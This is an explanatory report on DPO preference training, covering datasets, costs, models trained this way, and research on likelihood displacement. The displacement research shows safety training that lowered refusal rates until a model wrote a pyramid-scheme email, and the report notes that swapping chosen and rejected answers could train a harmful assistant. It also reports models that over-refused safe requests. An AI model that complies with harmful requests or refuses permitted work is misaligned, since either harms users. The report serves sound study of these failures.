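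### Public safety data

The harmlessness part of Anthropic's data contains about 42,000 pairs, roughly a quarter of the total. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers chose as more harmless and sorted them by what the model did.

| Chosen conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refused, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
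| Unhelpful: the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model complied or was offensive, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

The researchers sorted the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation, so the exact shares depend on their judgement. Even so, only about one in eight of the chosen conversations showed what a developer would want a model to do.

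DPO can still learn from the difference between two bad answers. The larger danger is that the fine-tuning step before DPO teaches the model to imitate harmful answers and nonsense, because Rafailov and colleagues advise people who reuse a dataset to fine-tune on its chosen answers first, and here those include bad ones. Chehbouni and colleagues followed this procedure with three small models, which afterwards refused many more unsafe requests but also many safe ones.

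Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get varied attacks, and the workers' prompts ranged from violent crime to what one would write in alphabet soup. The data has no label to separate serious prompts from trivial ones. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data than in the helpful part, so a model can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of harm.

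PKU-SafeRLHF avoids several of these faults. Ji and colleagues collected 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models, and 265,000 answers. Each answer is labeled safe or unsafe. Unsafe answers are also labeled with one of three levels of severity and one or more of 19 categories of harm, such as privacy violation or human trafficking. A user can throw out every pair in which both answers are unsafe, which isn't possible with Anthropic's labels.

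The dataset also has 166,800 preferences. Some are single overall verdicts, but others record separately which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. If someone asks how to pick a lock, detailed instructions might be rated more helpful and a refusal less harmful. Plain DPO uses only one verdict per pair, so the developer has to decide how to combine the two ratings, as Xu and colleagues did by putting safety first.

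PKU-SafeRLHF's licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, forbids commercial use. Its answers come from Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the data may be less useful for newer models, which may no longer make the same mistakes. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the data to train a harmful assistant. With DPO, this would take little more than swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

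Researchers still use both datasets. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (July 2026) describes experiments with Anthropic's comparisons and a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF.

### What makes a pair useful

Public datasets vary considerably in quality. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained the same models on five of them with identical settings. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.1 on 14 benchmarks before DPO, 54.0 after DPO on the Tülu 3 data, and 51.4 after DPO on UltraFeedback. DPO on HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset from NVIDIA, barely changed the score, at 50.4. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this partly to HelpSteer's small size, and they rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse.

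They then used a separate reward model to check which response in each pair ranked higher. In four of the five datasets, its ranking matched the label only 70% to 80% of the time. A mismatch doesn't always mean the label is wrong, since reward models also make mistakes and many pairs are close calls. Still, removing doubtful and redundant pairs helped. A filtered mixture of all five datasets, 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, did better than any single dataset on key benchmarks.

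Is it more important to have good chosen answers or bad rejected ones? Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, approached this by working out which model minimises the DPO loss for a given dataset. Write p_c for the probability of an answer among the chosen answers to a prompt and p_r for its probability among the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the best model satisfies

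$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training favours whatever is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the reference terms cancel and the result is simply p_c, so the model ends up exactly as good as the chosen answers.

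Pan and colleagues found that raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved the model, even when the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers stayed the same. They also found that changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. They conclude that developers should put their effort into the chosen answers, and that it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than those answers.

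With a typical beta, though, the model can go far beyond the chosen answers in whatever direction separates them from the rejected ones. At a beta of 0.1, the formula's exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling.

Geng and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They started with a Llama model whose answers averaged 5.9 bold section headings and used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. The average rose to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. When they reversed the DPO pairs, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed.

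They call the general idea the delta learning hypothesis. It holds that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers, even when neither is better than what it already writes. To test this at full scale, they took the Tülu 3 model from before DPO and replaced its preference data. In the original data, GPT-4o had picked the best answers from a pool that included answers from models with 70 billion parameters. In the new data, every chosen answer came from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills.

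| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote the rejected answers | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO on the original data | 63.0 |

Generating the new data took about 6% of the original computation and avoided the $10,000 cost of labels. Assuming that the larger Qwen model wrote the better answer is sometimes wrong, but GPT-4o's ratings matched that assumption in 80.5% of pairs.

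When the chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the model in training, the score rose only to 59.3. Widening the quality gap between the two answers helped only until the gap reached about half a point on a five-point scale. Training on pairs of very strong answers, from Qwen models with 72 billion and 32 billion parameters, made the model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both answers, and so trained the model away from good behaviour.

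These limits may explain part of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues. If the gaps between chosen and rejected answers in Pan's data were already wide enough, worse rejected answers would have added nothing. The two teams still disagree about the chosen answers, because in Geng's tests the quality of those answers stopped mattering much once it reached the level of the model being trained.

Developers already use delta learning. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe how the Allen Institute built it into Olmo 3, its next family of open models, by adding weak models to the pool and using the worst answer as the rejected one. Hugging Face arrived at a similar setup for SmolLM3. The benchmark gains are weak evidence of how a model behaves, however, and *where do llm values come from* reports that the DPO stage made one of the Olmo 3 models less safe.

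### Whose judgements the models inherit

A team that trains on UltraFeedback depends on OpenAI in two ways, because GPT-4 scored all the answers and OpenAI's models wrote some of them. Even PKU-SafeRLHF's 28 human annotators had help from GPT-4, according to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025).

This dependence also raises a legal question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists the dataset under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. But a model provider's terms of service may still restrict what customers do with its output, in particular whether they may train competing models on it.

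Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour an answer for its position, length or style, and a model trained on their choices can pick up the same habits. Sometimes the influence of other models is easy to see. Geng and Lambert list the sentence "My name is ChatGPT / Deepseek / Qwen" among the data problems they met in developing Olmo 3.

Delta learning removes the need for a judge, but the experiment still depended on earlier post-training. The Qwen models that wrote the answers had already been through Alibaba's post-training, and the Tülu model had already learned from answers by people and GPT-4o. The result therefore does not show that a team could start from nothing and get as far with only weak models.

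Human preference data would be an alternative, but little of it is public, partly because vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish it. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He points to NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human data for models.

Outsiders need both the preference data and the labelling instructions to check whether a model behaves in the ways its developers told labellers to prefer. UltraFeedback is more open because Cui and colleagues published the instructions they gave GPT-4. But OpenAI's preference training partly shaped how GPT-4 judges answers, and the company has not released the comparisons it used.

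## Who has trained models this way, and at what cost?

Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper. In the Stanford lecture *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024), who helped train the model, calls it the first DPO model to attract wide attention. Each training run took a few hours on 16 GPUs. On one chat benchmark, the model beat Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was ten times larger and had needed more than a million human comparisons. Hobbyists were soon running DPO on single rented GPUs, and large developers adopted it as one stage of longer training processes.

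### Zephyr-7B

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral. For supervised fine-tuning they used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They first trained on the whole set, but the resulting model got capital letters wrong and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They then corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

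The second stage was DPO on UltraFeedback, with one preference pair for each of about 64,000 prompts and a beta of 0.1. The learning rate peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the rate in the original DPO experiments. Lambert calls such rates weirdly low and says they later became standard. The team used TRL and DeepSpeed, and trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The released model was trained for one pass over the conversations and three over the preference pairs.

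The table compares it with other models of the time. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's answer.

| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7 billion | none | 6.84 | – |
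| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | none | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3 |

GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks, and it had also chosen the preferred answers in Zephyr's training data. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output, and long answers even when they are wrong. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those from their own 7-billion-parameter DPO model.

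Zephyr was also much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and code. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, it solved 28% of school maths problems, while Llama 2-Chat 70B solved 59%. The two scored about the same on programming problems, at 54% and 52%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 88%. So Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat mostly at conversation, with GPT-4 as the judge. Tunstall and colleagues also say that they left safety out of the project.

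How much of the result was due to DPO? The team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with a single pass of DPO where they used it:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then more fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO applied directly to the base model failed. The model never learned the format of a conversation, so after answering a question it would write empty turns for both speakers. In the third row, the model was trained to imitate the same chosen answers that DPO used. This made it worse, so the comparison with rejected answers must have mattered.

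Fine-tuning still accounted for most of the score. One pass of DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.4 points on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues describe both gains as large, although the AlpacaEval gain is well within the margin of error. The released model, trained for two more passes, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval. By then it ranked every training pair correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its chat scores had kept rising.

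DPO's lead did not last long, either. Lambert's lecture lists Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model from soon afterwards. Its developers used reinforcement learning and a new preference dataset, and it scored 8.09 on MT-Bench.

### The price of a run, and what it leaves out

Tunstall and colleagues report that their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) use a price of $2 an hour for an H100, the faster successor to the A100. At that rate, a Zephyr run costs $64 to $128. If fine-tuning and DPO each count as one experiment, the full recipe costs twice that, or up to $256, which is about what 300 human comparisons would cost in wages at the 80 to 90 cents each estimated in the previous section. The compute costs are rough because the hourly price is for a different chip and from two years later.

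The figure leaves out nearly everything that made the run possible:

- **The base model.** Mistral had already paid for pretraining. For scale, Ettinger and colleagues put the whole training of their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, most of it for pretraining.
- **The data.** At the rate that Geng and colleagues give for GPT-4o labels, UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts would cost about $2,400, and GPT-4 was dearer in 2023. The UltraChat conversations are extra.
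- **Other runs.** These include the discarded first attempt at fine-tuning, and the tests of how many passes to make in each stage.
- **People.** The paper has 14 authors, and they worked on Hugging Face's own cluster.

Trying different settings can cost more than the run that succeeds. For *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO many times on five Qwen 3 models, varying the learning rate and beta. For the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, nine runs took 169 H100-hours, or $338, which is about 19 hours or $38 per run. Testing the results took another 86 hours, or $172. On the larger preference dataset from Olmo 3, a single run with the same model took about 105 hours, or $210.

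A team that skips the search for good settings risks making its model worse. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the Olmo 3 data, Mahadik and colleagues estimate that a model trained with the best settings would beat the pre-DPO model in 73% of comparisons. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. Good settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes or datasets.

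A team also can't reliably pick the best run by its loss on held-out pairs. For the smallest model, the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat scores. The ranking of the runs was already informative after 20% to 30% of training, so a team can save some computing by stopping the poor ones there. I would therefore estimate that a careful DPO run on a model of this size costs a few hundred dollars in computing, not $38.

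### One GPU, and 512 processor cores

On 1 January 2024 the engineer Maxime Labonne published *Fine-tune Mistral-7b with Direct Preference Optimization*, a tutorial with all the code for a DPO run on one rented GPU. Labonne (2024) started with OpenHermes 2.5, a version of Mistral 7B that another hobbyist had fine-tuned, and trained it on Intel's public set of 12,900 answer pairs. In every pair the chosen answer came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and the rejected one from Llama 2-Chat 13B, so nobody had to judge which answer was better.

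Labonne compressed the model to 4 bits, added LoRA adapters and trained for 200 steps of 16 pairs, which covers about a quarter of the dataset. That run took about an hour on an A100 in Google Colab, a service that rents out GPUs through the browser, and cost about $2 at $2 an hour. Labonne needed "a few runs" to find settings that worked. Intel's recipe used a learning rate ten times higher and five times as many steps.

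The new model, NeuralHermes, gained an average of 6.7 points on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six tests. Labonne called the gain unexpectedly large and noted that much of it came from school maths problems. The model's Hugging Face page, *NeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*, lists gains of only 0.55 and 0.13 points on two other collections of tests. The loss dropped to almost zero within 50 steps, and Labonne suspected that the pairs were too easy to tell apart. A model can learn to distinguish GPT-4's style from Llama's without learning much about quality.

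The developer of *flammen17-py-DPO-7B*, a model on Hugging Face, credits Labonne's tutorial and used the same LoRA settings on an A100 in Colab, with a different dataset. Another tutorial, *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face*, suggests that a single GPU with 24 GB of memory should be enough if the user reduces the batch size and the length of the examples.

Tülu 2 was trained at a much larger scale than Zephyr. Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, then ran DPO with Zephyr's data and settings. To their surprise, the settings worked at all three sizes. The largest run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or about 86,000 core-hours. Google supported the work through a research programme, so there is no rental bill to compare with Zephyr's. According to Lambert, the same hardware could barely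 hold the two 70-billion-parameter models needed for PPO at that size.

| Scores before and after DPO | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (%) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| School maths (%) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| Questions in many languages | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
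| Average of seven tests | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

DPO improved conversation but did little for knowledge or reasoning. It made the two larger models much worse in languages other than English, probably because both the fine-tuning data and the preference pairs were mostly English. The 70-billion-parameter model's average score fell. Its answers became 40% longer, which may account for part of the gain on AlpacaEval.

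Ivison and colleagues hoped to save computing with QLoRA and tried it first for supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.1% with QLoRA and 73.9% with full training. The gap narrowed to 8 points at 70 billion parameters, but they decided against using QLoRA for DPO. Dettmers and colleagues had reported a better result for QLoRA, perhaps because the evaluation by Ivison and colleagues included long written answers. The cheapest hobbyist runs may give up some quality.

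### A stage in larger recipes

The Allen Institute used the Tülu 2 settings again for its first fully open model. *OLMo* (2024) reports the same beta, learning rate and three training passes, and cites Tülu 2 for them.

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with PPO, then switched to DPO for Llama 3 in July 2024, using it on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3, but found that DPO needed less computing on large models and performed better.

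Meta kept the rest of RLHF, though. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training. In each round, a reward model selected the best of the language model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO followed. The preference pairs came mostly from the newest batches, which Meta had collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so the data stayed close to the model's current output. Meta therefore avoided the expense of PPO but still needed a reward model and a steady supply of new comparisons.

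The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 (November 2024) from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. According to the list of released checkpoints in *Tulu 3* (2024), each model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right. The answers for the DPO stage came from a pool of 22 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000, many times the price of a Zephyr run.

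Olmo 3, which the institute released in late 2025, is the best publicly documented example. One version, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ettinger and colleagues first fine-tuned it on reasoning text from other models, but further fine-tuning on text from Qwen 3 32B made it worse. The model improved when they used the same Qwen text as the chosen answers for DPO, with rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. This is the delta learning described in the previous section. The final DPO dataset had 200,000 prompts, 32,778 of them from UltraFeedback and about 6% on safety.

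The table sets out the main post-training costs of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, four learning rates | 4 × 256 GPUs, 36 hours | 36,864 | $74,000 |
| DPO, one job | 64 GPUs, up to 18 hours | 1,152 | $2,300 |
| Extended reinforcement learning, for version 3.1 | 224 GPUs, 21 days | 112,896 | $226,000 |

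One DPO job cost less than a thousandth of the $2.75 million total. The team ran several jobs to compare learning rates, and the work took several days because the cluster was unstable, so the stage cost more than the table shows, though still far less than the reinforcement learning.

DPO also complicates other stages of training. Geng and Lambert describe cases in which the weaker of two fine-tuned models became much better than the other after DPO. Developers therefore have to try combinations across stages instead of just keeping the best model from each one, and every combination needs its own DPO run and tests.

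### Is DPO still in use?

Lambert lists four families of open models from the second half of 2025 that used DPO or a close relative:

| Model | Developer | Role of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, July 2025 | Hugging Face | on reasoning text, after fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | Allen Institute for AI | on reasoning text, between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| LFM2, November 2025 | Liquid AI | a version that corrects for length, on partly fresh answers, before RLVR |
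| Nemotron 3, December 2025 | NVIDIA | combined with a second loss, on answers scored by a reward model |

Lambert thinks DPO suits recipes like Olmo's, which draw on text from many other models, and that most laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better results. His list stops in December 2025, so it doesn't show which methods the largest open-weight models of late 2026 use.

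DPO was still routine in research in October 2026, and Mahadik and colleagues call it widely used. *WildTrace* (2026) and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) both study whether one can tell which texts a model has learned from, and both needed models with a known training history. The *WildTrace* team trained Olmo 3 7B with one pass of DPO on eight GPUs. The other team repeated the later training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, including its DPO stage. Neither project was about preference training, but both teams could include it because the Allen Institute had published the data and settings.

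In his 2024 lecture, Lambert told students that DPO had made it much easier to get into alignment research, but that academics still lacked the resources, above all human data, to do RLHF as companies did.

### Counting the models

There is no good count of DPO-trained models. Most developers of open models publish them on the Hugging Face Hub, where the page for a QLoRA version of Zephyr shows 2,461 adapters for the underlying base model. That figure includes adapters from every kind of training, including plain supervised fine-tuning, but it covers only one base model and leaves out models whose developers trained all the weights.

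Counting by dataset has similar problems. The more than 200 models trained on Anthropic's comparisons include reward models and models trained with PPO, and the count misses models whose developers don't name the dataset. The flammen17 model began as a blend of several existing models, and a blend can carry over the effects of DPO from those models without any mention on its page. Companies that run DPO privately or through a hosted service may publish nothing.

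Published models don't always have many users. NeuralHermes, one of the better-known hobbyist models, had 215 downloads in a recent month, and the QLoRA version of Zephyr had 12.

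## Can DPO make a model less safe when it is meant to do the opposite?

It can. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests. The share of training-set requests it refused dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the loss fell as it should. A team that judged the run by its loss, or by the chat benchmarks used for Zephyr, would probably have missed the problem.

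### How both answers can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on how far the gap between the two answers has widened, so the pair from the earlier worked example, with beta at 0.1, can reach the same loss in two ways:

| | At the start | Chosen answer gains | Both answers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −40 | −38 | −45 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −38 | −41 | −48 |
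| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

In the last column, the chosen answer is about 150 times less probable than at the start. The rejected answer's probability has fallen even further, so the loss is as low as in the previous column.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers must have gained what these two lost. The probability of one exact wording is far too small to matter by itself. But every answer depends on the same weights, so a change that makes one answer less likely usually makes many similar answers less likely too.

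Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls while the loss also falls. This is common, and in the public Zephyr run with QLoRA the average fell by 90. Displacement is benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

With displacement, the chosen answer often remains more likely than the rejected one, but both lose probability to other outputs. This differs from the failure that Yang and colleagues described in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, in which the model continues to prefer the rejected answer.

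### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier studies had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many pairs or tokens, or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues found that displacement also happens when DPO trains on one prompt with one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single random prompt. They did this ten times with different prompts. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

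| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and "No" with a space before it |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | "yes" and other spellings of it |

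The largest drop, in the last row, was harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. Gemma's drop was much smaller, but some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

The reversal can be temporary. When the researchers trained OLMo 1B with IPO, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 50 percentage points on average by step 25, but by step 100 nearly all the probability had gone to forms of "no". An ordinary training run passes over each pair only a few times, so it could end before any such recovery.

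Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model scores tokens. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every token in the vocabulary has its own list. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get the token's score. A higher score means a higher probability. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". What the two words share, such as being negative, largely cancels in the subtraction. Every other token, including "Yes", then gains or loses according to how well its list matches what is left.

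In a made-up example, each token has two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how ordinary it is. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2), and training moves the hidden state by that amount.

| Token | Its numbers | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1, 1 | 85% | +1 | 53.5% |
| "Never" | 2, −1 | 5% | −4 | 0.02% |
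| "Yes" | −1, 1 | 10% | +3 | 46.5% |

The difference between the scores of "No" and "Never" has shifted by 5 in favor of "No", so with beta at 0.1 the loss is again 0.474. But "Yes" is now nearly as likely as "No". In the real Gemma 2B, the direction from "Never" to "No" has a component of only 0.16 along the list for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it, so moving the hidden state that way barely raises the score of "No" itself.

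### Training a model to refuse

For the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2B IT each wrote two answers to every request, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. Otherwise, the ranking model PairRM chose the preferred answer. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs and tested it on the rest.

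Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell by the 41 points reported above. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test requests. Safety training often has to trade some helpfulness for more refusals, but none of this data was meant to teach helpfulness.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. One request was for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two answers both declined in a sentence and offered other help, differing only in wording, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

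A pair of refusals like this contains no information about whether to refuse. Training is meant to make one refusal less likely and the other more likely, but their hidden states are so similar, as with "No" and "Never", that both become less likely. Refusals in general then become less likely too, and the alternatives are mostly compliant responses.

The researchers also trained the models on only one kind of pair, either two refusals or two compliant answers. In both cases, refusal rates fell as they had with the full dataset.

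All these pairs were on-policy, which is usually an advantage for a model that is already well trained. But two answers from the same model to the same request tend to be similar, and a safer model produces more pairs of refusals. So a developer who runs iterative DPO to improve safety could run into this problem more often as the model gets safer.

### Filtering the pairs, or adding a fine-tuning term

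Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

H_c is the sum of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected one. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Roughly, the first term measures how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's, and the second measures how much training on the chosen answer raises its probability. A high score therefore predicts displacement. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training.

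The derivation treats hidden states as if training could adjust each one freely, and covers only the immediate effect of an update. The better evidence for the score is a test on UltraFeedback. The researchers ranked the pairs by CHES score and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability when the pairs had higher scores, and gained probability when the pairs had the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure proposed earlier, did not predict displacement.

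The plain score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so for the safety data the researchers used a version that divides by length. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and compared this with two other fixes. One added an ordinary fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss, which rises as the chosen answer becomes less likely. The other replaced the pairs with human-labelled answers from a range of models.

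| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO plus a fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the fine-tuning term |

Filtering increased refusals more than the fine-tuning term did, even though the chosen answers still lost probability. Most of that probability presumably went to other refusals. A fall in the log-probability of the chosen answers therefore does not prove harm.

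The filter has to be strict. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. A team that has already labelled which answers are refusals could try a simpler filter that drops every pair whose two answers have the same label, since those pairs tended to have the highest scores.

These results come from two fairly small models trained only on unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always has this effect, and they note that developers have used it successfully on many models. Their experiment does not cover mixed datasets like that of Olmo 3, in which about 6% of the prompts are on safety.

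### What later work has added

Researchers still disagree about why DPO can make chosen answers less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes this to spillover between pairs. An update on one pair also changes the probability of similar answers in other pairs, so it can make a chosen answer there less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to the implicit reward, which does not properly account for answers outside the dataset.

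Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, traced displacement to the KL penalty. If t is an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, each answer contributes t log t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This contribution is zero at t = 1 and negative below that, with a minimum at t = 0.37, so an answer that loses probability reduces the penalty. The total over all possible answers cannot fall below zero, because when some answers lose probability, others must gain it.

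But Pipano and colleagues proved that the same DPO loss follows from an objective that adds up the penalty only over answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, which is very likely, the best policy under that objective cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset to 37% or less of its original value. The proof shows that the loss permits this outcome, but it concerns ideal solutions, so a particular training run may behave differently.

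Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. In practice, this divides beta by t for each answer, so an answer that has lost half its probability gets twice the beta. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries with both losses, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's summaries:

| Passes over the data | DPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
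|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

Of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first training pass, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model. The result also casts doubt on copying Zephyr's three passes, although they improved that model's chat scores. The experiment did not measure safety.

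Some further evidence supports the fine-tuning term. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a version of DPO with such a term largely suppressed the fall in the probability of chosen answers, though the study did not test the effect of removing the term. The problem also extends beyond safety. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to weaken mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to a maths problem are correct, so when a correct answer loses probability, a wrong one is likely to gain it.

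Safety training with DPO can also work well. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with methods that steer a model by editing its hidden state instead of its weights. With the same training data, DPO gave the strongest control over safety, and it improved steadily as the data grew.

### How deep does the change go?

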